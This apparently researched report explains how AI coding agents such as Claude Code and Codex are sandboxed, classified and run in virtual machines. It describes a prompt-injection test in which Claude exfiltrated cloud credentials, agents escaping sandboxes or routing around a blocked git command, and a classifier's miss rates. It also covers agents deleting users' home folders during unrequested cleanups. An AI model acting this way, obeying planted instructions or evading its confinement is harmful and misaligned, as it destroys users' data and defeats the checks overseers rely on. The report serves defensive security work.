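# Running AI coding agents in virtual machines, and why users distrust the vendors' own software

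## What a coding agent can do on a computer, and the ways to isolate it

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do much of the work of developing software, including reading and editing source files, installing packages and running commands. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are widely used examples. Earlier assistants only suggested code, and the programmer decided what to do with it. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, sort such tools into six levels of autonomy. They see an important change in security at the level where an agent executes actions instead of proposing them, because a flaw can then affect the developer's machine as well as the code.

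By default, an agent runs under the account of the person who starts it, often on the computer that holds their mail, passwords and other work. Some users therefore put the whole agent in a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer that runs as a program on the real one. Many worry about what the model might do. Others also distrust the vendor, the company that supplies the agent, and would rather not have its program or installer on their machine.

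### One task, from prompt to result

An agent has two parts, which usually run in different places. The model runs on the vendor's servers. The harness is the program that sends prompts and files to the model and carries out the commands the model requests. Claude Code and Codex CLI, the version of Codex that runs in a terminal, are both harnesses, and they run on the user's machine.

Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a guide for developers, follows the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" through four turns. The harness sends the request to the model, along with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model cannot run anything itself, so it replies with a structured request to run `npm test`, the project's test command. The harness runs the command on the user's machine, three tests fail, and the harness sends the output back. In the next turn, the model requests `auth.ts`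 and its test file, and the harness reads them from disk and sends back their contents. The model then requests an edit and a second test run, and the tests pass. The loop ends when the model replies with an ordinary sentence and no further request.

Codex works the same way. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that each request to OpenAI's servers carries the conversation so far, including the output of earlier commands. When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version. The harness therefore runs the model's commands on the user's computer and sends everything it reads for the model to the vendor's servers. Both vendors also sell cloud versions, where the commands, like the model, run on the vendor's machines.

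In this example, the harmless-looking `npm test` line matters most for security because it runs whatever code the project's tests and packages contain.

### What an ordinary account exposes

A program generally inherits the permissions of the account that started it, so Claude Code can use "any command you could run", according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. That account usually has access to much more than the one project folder and test runner needed to fix a test.

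NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, written by the company's AI red team (staff who attack systems to test them), lists secrets commonly found on a developer's machine: SSH keys in `~/.ssh`, which give access to servers and code hosts; cloud credentials in `~/.aws`; and API tokens in `.env` files, often inside the project. Browsers also store small files that keep users logged in to mail, banking and company systems, and someone who copies these files may not need the password. Other projects on the machine may belong to different clients or employers.

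Write access is as serious as read access. A terminal runs the commands in `~/.zshrc` every time it opens, so a bad line added to that file can keep running for months after the agent's session ends. Vendors ship restrictions on what their agents can do. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default denies network access to the commands it runs and lets them write only inside the active workspace.

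### Four dangers

Arguments about where to run an agent often go wrong because the two sides have different dangers in mind. Four dangers need to be considered separately.

A coding agent can cause damage by accident, without any attacker. The model may misread the situation and delete the wrong folder, or pursue its goal in a way nobody wanted. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a task. It adds that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions.

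In a **prompt injection** attack, an attacker plants text in something the agent reads to make the agent do what the attacker wants. The NVIDIA team considers this the primary threat and says the text can arrive in malicious repositories, pull requests and instruction files. Anthropic tested a variant on its own staff in February 2026. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Its routine setup steps included an instruction to read the cloud credentials in `~/.aws` and post them to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials out in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, defenses that check whether an action matches what the user asked for could not detect the attack.

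**Malicious packages.** Most software depends on packages that strangers wrote. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker gets code into one of these packages and reaches everyone who installs it, as happened with the Axios package in March 2026. The hostile code runs like any other program when the agent installs the package or runs the tests, so the attacker does not have to deceive the model. A better-behaved model helps only if it notices the malicious package before the code runs.

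**Unwanted behavior by the vendor's own program.** The harness might collect more data than the user wants, or an update might make it worse. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) calls this the vendor trust risk: the vendor can read the user's prompts and files and execute arbitrary commands on the user's machine. The paper does not accuse vendors of abusing this access. The data collection Anthropic discloses in *Data usage* is mild. By default, Claude Code sends Anthropic figures on speed, reliability and use, which Anthropic says contain no code or file paths, and sends error logs to an outside service, Sentry. Users can turn off both.

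Security designs tend not to treat the vendor as a threat. Anthropic sorts the risks of agents into misuse by the user, misbehavior by the model and attacks from outside, which leaves out Anthropic itself. Vyskočil and colleagues mention the risk from the vendor but exclude it from the threats their tool, Terok, tries to prevent. Approval requests and built-in restrictions cannot restrain the vendor's harness, because the harness itself displays the requests and turns on the restrictions.

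### Asking first and limiting reach

Coding agents have two kinds of safeguard that are easily confused. A permission prompt lets the user approve or reject an action before the agent takes it, and isolation limits what the action can reach once it runs. UT Austin's lecture *Permissions and sandboxing* summarizes them as two questions, "what it can touch, when to ask", and OpenAI's *Sandbox* also describes them as different controls that work together.

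In the failing-test example, the harness shows `npm test` and the user approves it. The prompt gives no protection after that, because the test runner starts other programs and, as NVIDIA points out, the harness can neither see nor control what happens inside them. Rules that forbid particular commands have the same weakness. Vyskočil and colleagues mention reports of agents that lost the use of the `git` command and got the same result through a Python script. If isolation keeps the SSH keys out of the agent's reach, the test runner and everything it starts can't reach them either, so the protection doesn't depend on judging the command.

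In current versions of Claude Code, the usual starting mode sends most actions to a classifier instead of asking a person to approve them. The classifier is a model that blocks actions it classes as risky. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes this as a control on each action, not as an isolation boundary.

Even an isolated agent can ruin the project if it can write to it, and can leak whatever it can read if it has network access. Anthropic notes that prompts and the files Claude reads go to the model's provider with or without a sandbox. A virtual machine therefore doesn't help users whose main fear is that the vendor will see their source code, if the code is inside it.

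### Kernels and hypervisors

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the memory, the disks and the network hardware, and every other program has to go through it to open a file or make a connection. The kernel checks whether the program has permission for each request. Several ways of isolating an agent rely only on making these checks stricter, so they all fail if an attacker finds a bug that gets past the kernel.

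Such bugs turn up regularly. The Linux kernel has 40 million lines of code, according to shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation*. In April 2026 researchers disclosed a flaw they named Copy Fail, which had been in Linux since 2017. The University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* says it lets an ordinary user change four bytes in the kernel's in-memory copy of any file that user can read. That is enough to gain root, the administrator account with full control of the system, and a working exploit takes 732 bytes of Python. This is a more practical concern for coding agents than for a word processor because agents run code of unknown quality all day.

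A hypervisor is the software that creates and runs virtual machines. Each virtual machine has a simulated processor, memory and disk, and runs a complete operating system with its own kernel. The user's computer and its operating system are the host, and the operating system inside the virtual machine is the guest. An attacker who breaks the guest's kernel controls the guest, but needs another flaw, in the hypervisor or its simulated devices, to reach the host. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* of July 2026 describes one such flaw, Januscape, a 16-year-old hole in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Exploit code was public, but the university knew of no attacks that had used it.

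### Five ways to isolate an agent

The table runs roughly from the least separation to the most.

| Method | What separates the agent | What it shares with the host |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate user account | File permissions | The kernel, the hardware and any file open to all accounts |
| Built-in sandbox | Rules that the host's kernel applies to certain programs | The kernel, the user's account, and the files and network addresses the rules allow |
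| Container | A restricted view of files, programs and network | The kernel and any folders the user connects |
| MicroVM or full VM | A hypervisor and a second kernel | The physical hardware, the hypervisor, and any folders or clipboard the user connects |
| Separate physical machine | Different hardware | The local network, if both are on it, and any keys or accounts the user copies over |

A separate account takes minutes to set up, but *Coding Agents in KVM* (Nagashima, 2026) describes a problem with administrator rights. The agent cannot install or repair system software without them, but if its rights are unrestricted, it can bypass the separation.

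A built-in sandbox is a set of restrictions that the harness applies through the host's kernel, using Seatbelt on macOS or a tool such as bubblewrap on Linux. It needs no second operating system, but its coverage varies. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, restricts shell commands but not every helper program the harness starts.

A container packages a program with the files it needs, and the kernel hides most of the rest of the system from it. Docker is the best-known tool for making containers. People overrate containers because they feel like small separate computers, though they share the host's kernel. UCLA's *Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability Copy Fail* lists escape from a container to the host among the flaw's consequences. On Macs, products such as Docker Desktop run Linux containers inside a Linux virtual machine, so the containers share that machine's kernel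 and not the Mac's. An intermediate option, gVisor, puts a substitute kernel between the container and the real one. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) notes that this slows programs that call on the kernel often.

A full virtual machine can hold an entire desktop system, and the agent can have administrator rights inside it without having them anywhere else. A microVM is a virtual machine stripped down to start quickly and use little memory. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system for running agents on Firecracker, microVM software chosen because it starts fast enough to give every job its own machine.

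Running an agent on a separate computer avoids the risk of a hypervisor failure, since there is no virtual machine to escape from. Nagashima considers this a credible choice for anyone with spare hardware. However, a separate computer doesn't restrict network access or protect keys that the user has placed on it.

The order is only a rough guide. Prasakis (2026) accepts in *SideKernel* that containers isolate less well than microVMs, but declines to rank Seatbelt against a microVM because the ranking depends on the attack. Configuration can also reverse the order. A virtual machine with access to the user's whole home folder protects that folder less than a built-in sandbox that blocks access to it.

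### The positions that follow

Some people think the built-in sandbox is enough for everyday work because it blocks the most likely harms with little effort. Kingscote (2026), a security engineer, leans this way in *Sandboxing and AI*, writing that off-the-shelf sandboxes may suffice for local coding agents. Others want the agent to act freely inside a virtual machine that the user controls, with no access to the host. A third group would move the agent, or only the commands it runs, elsewhere, such as to the vendor's cloud or a spare computer. The most distrustful also want to guard against the vendor's own software, and think it does not belong on a machine with personal data.

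## The case for the sandbox built into the agent

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that an agent's safety should not depend on a person reading every request. People tire of permission prompts and start approving them without looking, but a limit enforced by the operating system works even when no one is paying attention. A limit that comes with the agent also covers people who would never set up anything stronger. Anthropic rates the effort of setting up its built-in sandbox as minimal on a Mac and low on Linux, compared with high for a virtual machine.

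### Why the vendors want fewer prompts

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a shell command or using the network. Within weeks Anthropic noticed what it calls approval fatigue. It found from usage data that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and that the more prompts people saw, the less attention they paid to each. It concluded that human supervision of each action was fallible, and put most of its engineering effort into limiting what the agent can reach. When it added a sandbox that let commands run freely inside set limits, permission prompts fell by 84%.

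A 93% approval rate doesn't prove much by itself, because most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful reader would also approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides better evidence. By then users were approving 97% of permission prompts, yet they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do reject some kinds of request often. Anthropic also had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

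The testers were not risking their own files, so people may be more careful on their own machines. Anthropic was also using the result to promote an alternative to prompts. Even so, fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline over a session.

Many users also switch the prompts off. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's terminal version had added rules that approve certain shell commands in advance. Many of those rules approved a whole interpreter such as Python, which in practice allows any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

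OpenAI makes the same argument for Codex. It says the sandbox reduces approval fatigue and lets users rely on "enforced limits" as well as on the agent's intentions. But Codex applies its sandbox automatically, while Claude Code's is off until the user turns it on. The argument that a default protects people who never change their settings therefore fits Codex much better.

### How Claude Code confines a shell command

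Anthropic calls its built-in sandbox the sandboxed Bash tool, after the shell that runs typed commands on many systems. Users turn it on by typing `/sandbox` in a session. Seatbelt comes with macOS, but Linux users may have to install bubblewrap and socat, a small program that relays network traffic. The sandbox has no native Windows version, so Claude Code runs commands there without one unless the user installs WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows.

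Suppose the model requests `npm test`, the command from the earlier example. Anthropic sets these default file limits for the test runner and everything it starts:

- The command can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any other folders the user has added.
- It can read almost the whole computer.

The second default, which surprises people, lets a sandboxed test read the cloud credentials in `~/.aws` and the keys in `~/.ssh`. Anthropic supplies no list of credential files to block, so users have to name those files themselves or turn on a setting that blocks reads from the rest of their home folder.

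The sandbox limits network access through a proxy, a program that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox and that passes traffic only to approved hosts. On Linux, the command runs in a separate network namespace, a private view of the network with no connection to the real one. On a Mac, Seatbelt blocks nearly all direct connections. The list of approved hosts starts empty, and Claude Code prompts the user the first time a command needs a new host, unless a classifier is handling approvals. Programs that ignore the proxy settings, including most database drivers, cannot connect.

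The file and network limits depend on each other. When it announced the sandbox, Anthropic pointed out that without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out SSH keys. An agent with no file limit could escape the sandbox and gain network access. Since the agent can read most files by default, the network limit is the main protection for secrets.

It is easy to make the list of approved hosts too permissive. Anthropic warns that approving a broad site such as github.com can give data a way out. By default, the proxy also relies on the hostname a program gives it and does not decrypt traffic, so hostile code might use domain fronting, in which a program names an approved host but reaches a different one. When a command needs a key, Claude Code can give it a placeholder and have the proxy insert the real key in requests to chosen hosts. This requires an experimental setting that lets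 the proxy decrypt traffic.

Two other defaults allow commands to run outside the sandbox. If a command fails inside it, Claude may ask to run the command again outside. In manual mode the user sees a prompt marked "unsandboxed", but in a session that skips permissions, the command runs without one. And if the sandbox can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. Anyone who relies on the sandbox as a barrier should set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false, which stops the retries, and `failIfUnavailable` to true, which makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start.

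### What stays outside, and the sandbox runtime

The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's own tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages run inside the harness, where permission rules govern them. Blocking shell commands from reading `~/.aws` does not stop the Read tool from reading it, and the sandbox's list of approved hosts does not limit the tool that fetches web pages. Anthropic leaves these tools out of the sandbox because they do not start arbitrary programs.

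That reason does not apply to two other exceptions, MCP servers and hooks. MCP servers are helper programs that connect an agent to outside services, such as databases and issue trackers, using a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Hooks are commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments, such as after each edit. Both can come from other people, and both have the user's full access when they run on the user's machine.

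Users can also exempt commands that don't work in the sandbox, most often Docker. An exempted command runs without file or network limits. Some of these commands take their instructions from a file in the project, which Claude can edit inside the sandbox before asking to run the command outside it.

Anthropic's sandbox runtime closes most of these gaps. It is a separate, open-source package that applies the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap limits to a whole program. The user installs it, writes a settings file and starts the agent with `srt claude`. Claude Code then runs inside the sandbox, along with its file tools, hooks and local MCP servers. The runtime's defaults are stricter, with no network access and almost no write access. Claude Code can't work until the user allows writes to the project, a temporary folder and its own configuration, as well as connections to Anthropic's servers.

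Anthropic warns that a session with write access to the configuration folder could add a hook or an MCP server, which would run without limits the next time the user starts Claude Code normally. The user has to block the relevant files separately. On Linux, the runtime lists the files to protect only once, at launch, so it doesn't reliably protect a repository that the agent downloads during the session. Anthropic still labels the runtime a beta research preview. It takes less effort than a virtual machine but more than typing `/sandbox`, which weakens the argument from convenience.

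### Auto mode

Anthropic also addresses approval fatigue with auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions. Auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans since August 2026.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the harness first allows actions that cannot change anything, such as searching files, and actions the user has approved in advance with a narrow rule. It ignores broad rules, such as one that allows all Python commands. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them afterwards through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

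The classifier first runs a quick yes-or-no check, tuned to err on the side of blocking, which clears most actions. If that check flags an action, a slower one reasons through the case. The classifier sees the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes. It does not see Claude's explanations, so Claude can't persuade it to approve an action, and it does not see the contents of files or web pages, so text planted in them can't reach it directly. A separate program scans that material for prompt injections before Claude reads it and adds a warning if it finds any. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

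The classifier is meant to stop actions like one recorded in Anthropic's internal incident log. A user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a project), and Claude listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete them there. The classifier would block this because the user may have meant only the local copies and the deletion could not be undone.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It also missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had approved. Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping permissions and "arguably a regression" for people who read every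 prompt carefully.

The later study with paid testers suggests that few people belong to the second group. The classifier blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw. The testers caught only six of those it missed, so about 110, or roughly one in ten, got past both. That is a large improvement on the testers alone, but still a high failure rate for anything that has to act as a barrier.

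Anthropic also reports two outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs ran 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of several models. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex with its automatic reviewer.

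In the second test, Claude models with no classifier gave way in only 0.09% of attempts on average. Nearly all the resistance therefore came from the models, which limits what the test shows about auto mode. The comparison with Codex is also out of date, because OpenAI updated its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

### What Codex restricts by default

Codex's default limits on writing and network access are the same on every operating system. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that commands can still read files almost anywhere. Commands can write in the workspace, which consists of the folder where the user started Codex and temporary folders. OpenAI adds that Codex asks the user before it edits a file elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network. If the folder isn't under version control, Codex recommends a read-only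 mode because the user would have no easy way to undo its edits.

The means of enforcement differ from system to system.

| System | What enforces the limits | What the user has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| macOS | Seatbelt | Nothing |
| Linux | bubblewrap, plus seccomp, a kernel feature that restricts what programs may ask of the kernel | Install bubblewrap |
| Windows with WSL2 | The same as Linux | Install bubblewrap inside WSL2 |
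| Native Windows | OpenAI's own sandbox, with restricted accounts and firewall rules | Approve the setup as an administrator, or use a weaker version |

OpenAI had the most trouble with Windows. Wiesen considered using Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine that Microsoft already offers, and he accepts that it is "a much stronger box". But Codex has to work on the user's real project with the user's real tools, and a disposable desktop would need its own setup and a way to move files in and out. Windows Sandbox is also missing from the Home edition of Windows. This is the most concrete version of the vendors' argument that a stronger barrier protects fewer customers if many of them can't run it or would have to rebuild their tools inside it.

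OpenAI's first attempt avoided asking for administrator rights. It created an identity only for the sandbox, with permission to write in the workspace. Windows then allowed a write only if both the user and this identity had permission. This worked for files, but without administrator rights OpenAI could only restrict the network by changing settings so that common tools would send their traffic nowhere. A program that ignored those settings could still connect. Wiesen called this protection "advisory" and judged it too weak to stop hostile code.

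The current version creates two Windows accounts. Commands that should have no network access run under one of them, and a firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from that account. An administrator must approve this setup once. If a company's policy forbids that, OpenAI offers the older design as a fallback.

Codex restricts network access more than Claude Code by default, but less once the user turns on network access for commands. OpenAI says those commands can then connect anywhere unless the user also limits them to particular hosts through a second setting. OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex inside its sandbox, with a company list of permitted destinations and approval for unfamiliar ones.

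Codex has a counterpart to auto mode, called Auto-review, in which a second agent answers approval requests. It is off by default and has a narrower job than auto mode, because it considers only actions that already need approval, such as a request to leave the sandbox. The sandbox stays in place around everything else. Codex's default is safer on this point because Claude Code's default setup has no sandbox, so a dangerous shell command that the classifier wrongly approves runs with the user's full access.

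Users who want finer control can write their own rules. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system, still in beta, that lets users block commands from reading any `.env` file in the project, for example. Like Claude Code, Codex leaves most secrets readable until the user adds a rule like this.

### When Anthropic recommends something stronger

Anthropic says the built-in sandbox reduces risk but is not "a complete isolation boundary". It suggests starting with the sandbox for everyday work on one's own machine, when the aim is to see fewer permission prompts. For unattended work, Anthropic considers the sandbox insufficient on its own because it confines only shell commands.

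The strictest advice is about `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, an option that lets Claude Code act without asking in almost every case. Anthropic tells users always to run such sessions inside a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime, so that the boundary also encloses the file tools, hooks and MCP servers. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code won't start with this option under the root account. It will start on an ordinary laptop with no boundary, so users have to follow the rest of the advice themselves. A quarter of interactive sessions start in this mode, so some users are probably ignoring the advice.

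Anthropic has softened its advice on auto mode. At launch, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using the mode in isolated environments. Anthropic now says that isolation adds protection to unattended auto mode sessions but isn't required, as it is for sessions that skip permissions. The strengthened classifier partly justifies the change. But the classifier lets through one in ten clearly dangerous commands, which is still a good reason to keep the agent isolated.

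Anthropic recommends virtual machines only for users whose security policy calls for a separate kernel, or who can't otherwise meet their legal or company requirements. It agrees that a dedicated virtual machine gives the strongest separation of the options it lists. Anthropic and the people who use one every day therefore disagree about when the extra separation is worth the effort.

OpenAI similarly lets users give Codex full access inside a container when its Linux sandbox can't run there, with the container serving as the boundary. It advises doing this only with trusted projects, because a malicious one could steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex login.

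### The harness decides what to confine

The main objection to a built-in sandbox is that the harness, which turns the restrictions on, can also run commands outside them. Anthropic acknowledges this weakness. A persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's click can get Claude Code to run a command outside the sandbox. The first version of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, avoided this by running the whole agent inside a virtual machine, with no program outside it that could grant an exception.

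The harness also reads settings from the project it is working on, and a stranger may have written them. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code ran code before the user had consented to anything. In the most direct case, a developer downloads a repository whose settings file defines a hook, intending to review someone's changes. Claude Code read that file and ran the hook at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads such files.

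A related problem lasted longer. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could turn unsandboxed retries back on after the user had turned them off in their own settings. Anthropic has since stopped projects from overriding the user's choice, but a project's other sandbox settings still apply. These include its list of commands to run outside the sandbox, although those commands go through the normal permission checks. To make Claude Code ignore these settings too, the user has to turn off retries with a startup option, or an administrator has to turn them off for the whole organization.

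The other part of the objection is that an agent can do harm without leaving the sandbox, because trusted programs outside it later act on the files the agent writes. Git, the version control program, runs scripts stored in a project's `.git/hooks` folder when the user saves a set of changes. If an agent could plant a script there, the script would run with the user's full access the next time the user saved changes from an ordinary terminal. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*, reported that researchers had found ways around the sandboxes of several leading coding agents.

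Both vendors respond by making the riskiest files read-only. Codex protects the `.git` folder and two folders that hold agent settings. Claude Code protects a longer list, including Git's hooks, the settings folders of two popular code editors, shell startup files and its own configuration. Users can't exempt individual entries. The protection sometimes interferes with normal work. If a Git command needs to replace one of these files, it fails, and Claude may offer to rerun it outside the sandbox.

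Anthropic's broader reply is that the old, widely used components across its products, the hypervisors and kernel filters, have been dependable, and that the failures came from software it wrote around them. It has published the code of its sandbox runtime so that others can check it. This is a fair defense of Seatbelt and bubblewrap, but it is less reassuring about a built-in sandbox as a whole, because the code that decides when to apply them is part of the newer, weaker software.

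No list of protected files can cover the project itself, because editing the project is the agent's job. An agent asked to fix a test can change what `npm test` does, and if the user later runs that command in an ordinary terminal, the altered command runs with the user's full access. Any form of isolation that shares a writable project folder has this problem, including a virtual machine. Anthropic advises users to review the folders they left writable after each unattended session under the sandbox runtime. The user still has to read what the agent did, but once per session instead of once per command.

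## The case for a virtual machine the user controls

Developers routinely install system packages, start databases and change settings, and a built-in sandbox has to block some of this work to be useful. When it does, the user must approve an exception or turn the sandbox off. People who run agents in their own virtual machines instead let the agent do almost anything on a machine that holds nothing they would mind losing.

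The README of clawk, a tool for creating such virtual machines, calls the result "a whole machine the agent can own". It also points out that if the user shares no folders with the virtual machine, the host's disk isn't connected to it, so the safety of the host's files doesn't depend on access rules. A built-in sandbox hides the files with such rules, and a mistake in one can expose them.

The barrier also works the same way whichever harness the user picks. A hypervisor runs outside the guest, so a flaw in Claude Code or Codex can't switch it off. One user in *Advice for local sandboxing*, a thread on the Julia programming language's forum, said a main motive was that they did not trust the guard rails built into coding agents and preferred to do the isolation themselves.

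The vendor's installer can run inside the guest too. As metachris.dev's *Sandbox Your AI Dev Tools* shows, a standard way to install Claude Code is a single command that downloads a script from Anthropic and runs it. On the host, that script has the full access of the user's account, while in a guest it can reach only what is there. The README of agent-vm, another such tool, urges readers never again to install "attack vectors such as npm, claude or even Docker" on the host. Most people who describe their setups are less suspicious of the vendor and worry more about accidents and malicious packages.

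### Accidents on the host

In December 2025 a Reddit user asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted Claude's own diagnosis of what went wrong. It had run this command:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first three names are project folders, but `~/` means the user's home folder, and `rm -rf` deletes folders and their contents without asking for confirmation. According to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, the user lost documents, years of project files and the Mac's store of saved passwords. Claude Code could no longer log in because its credentials were in the home folder. Docker tells the story to promote the sandbox it sells for agents, but the command is not in doubt.

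In July 2026 the technology investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in his Mac's home folder to Codex, which was running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records that a sub-agent, a helper started by the main agent, ran `rm -rf` on the whole folder during a cleanup. Shumer stopped it partway. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Shumer had been using full-access mode. It also relays an X post by the developer Joey Kudish, who had backups. Kudish said that after finishing his task, the model began a cleanup he had not requested, and a sub-agent deleted files from his home folder.

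OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explained the cause in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Programs find the home folder through a setting called `HOME`. The model tried to point this setting at a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This mostly happened when users had given Codex full access, without the sandbox or Auto-review. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reported that OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare and said they should not happen even with full access. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reported that OpenAI patched the bug in August.

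A student described a third case in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a March 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum. The student had told Codex to delete unnecessary files in a project folder. Codex began deleting files across the whole `C:` drive, and the student noticed only when error messages appeared about files Codex could not remove. By then it had deleted about 700 GB.

A built-in sandbox that was on and working would also have prevented most of this damage by blocking writes outside the project. The accidents are therefore evidence against running an agent with no barrier, but they don't show that the barrier has to be a virtual machine. The case for a virtual machine depends more on why people remove the other barriers.

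*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files, covering 13 harnesses. In 41 of the reports, a sandbox fitted the work badly. Some sandboxes blocked test suites, builds or access to the graphics processor, and others failed to protect files inside their limits. According to the paper, repeated offers to rerun a command outside the sandbox push users to turn the sandbox off. In 80 reports, the user had automatic approval turned on. Leaving permission prompts on doesn't always prevent losses. Docker cites an October 2025 report by the developer Mike Wolak, who lost every file his account owned on an Ubuntu system although he had not told Claude Code to skip permissions.

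Of the 207 reports that described real harm or a demonstrated attack, 39% involved deletion and 42% involved harm outside the project. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% led to permanent loss of at least some data. These figures can't show how often accidents happen, because people are more likely to report dramatic losses.

They also show a limit of virtual machines, which is that a virtual machine doesn't protect a project that exists only inside it. More than half of the harm stayed inside the project, so the user still needs a copy elsewhere, for example on GitHub. Zhong and colleagues propose a different remedy, a Linux file system called YoloFS that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent what each command changed and lets it undo that command. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight.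 In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject them. Reversing specific changes is more precise than restoring a whole virtual machine to an earlier state, and a user could run YoloFS inside a virtual machine.

### KVM-Agent

Nagashima, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the most detailed case for a virtual machine in presenting KVM-Agent, an open-source tool released in November 2026. It builds an Ubuntu desktop in a virtual machine and installs Codex, Claude Code and two open-source harnesses there. Three existing programs do most of the work:

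- KVM, part of the Linux kernel, uses features of the processor to run the guest's code at close to normal speed while keeping it separate from the host.
- QEMU supplies the hardware that the guest appears to have, such as its disk, network card and screen.
- libvirt keeps each machine's settings, starts and stops it, and manages its storage and network connections.

None of the three depends on an AI company, so the user can change the harness or the model and keep the same barrier.

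Nagashima wants agents to be able to install compilers and repair broken dependencies, which requires administrator rights. That rules out a separate account on the host, because full administrator rights would let the agent bypass the separation between accounts. Containers can expose the host if the user connects the wrong folder or grants extra privileges. Docker and Podman, an alternative that needs no central background service, can both run without root, but this complicates networking and resource limits, and containers still share the host's kernel.

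Running an agent on spare hardware ties up a whole computer, and if an attacker takes over its operating system, the user has to recover it from outside. Virtual machines let several projects share one computer, and the user can replace a compromised guest from a host the agent does not control. The host can also manage the network connection, which keeps the Wi-Fi password out of the guest.

The design assumes that an attacker may gain full control of the guest, so its rules concern what the guest contains and connects to. Each project gets its own virtual machine, so a malicious package in one project can't read another's code or keys, but the software doesn't enforce this convention. The guest has no shared host folders, no access to the host's container service and no direct access to physical devices. Users copy out the results they want, and the host quarantines the files for review.

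Passwords, passkeys and recovery codes for GitHub, OpenAI and Anthropic stay on the host or another trusted computer. When a program in the guest needs to sign in, the user approves the request in a browser outside the guest, and the guest receives a token. The token shouldn't allow changes to billing or spending limits. The host also keeps a separate SSH key for each virtual machine, so the user can log in to recover it.

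Nagashima makes one exception for convenience by letting the host and guest share a clipboard, because users often need to copy a sign-in link from the guest to the host's browser. This may expose other things the user copies, including passwords, to the guest. Nagashima considers the convenience worth the risk, but someone who uses a password manager all day might reasonably disagree.

The design suits research where keeping the source code secret is not the main concern, since anyone who takes over the guest can read the project. Other risks remain, such as the agent turning off a firewall inside the guest. So far the evidence for the design is practical experience. Nagashima's small team has used KVM-Agent in four projects and found it manageable to run. The team has not yet measured how much effort setup and recovery take, or tested the controls against a fully compromised guest.

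### Three people's setups

Three programmers have published the details of the virtual machines they use every day. Their reasons differ, and so do the precautions they take.

In *My Paranoid Coding Machine Setup*, Brendan Long (2026) worries about malware and accidents. Domenic Denicola, who writes at domenic.me, mainly wants agents that keep working while he is away from his desk. In *Coding Agent VMs on NixOS with microvm.nix*, Michael Stapelberg (2026) wants to stop reviewing commands without risking his personal files.

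| | Long, November 2026 | Denicola, July 2026 | Stapelberg, February 2026 |
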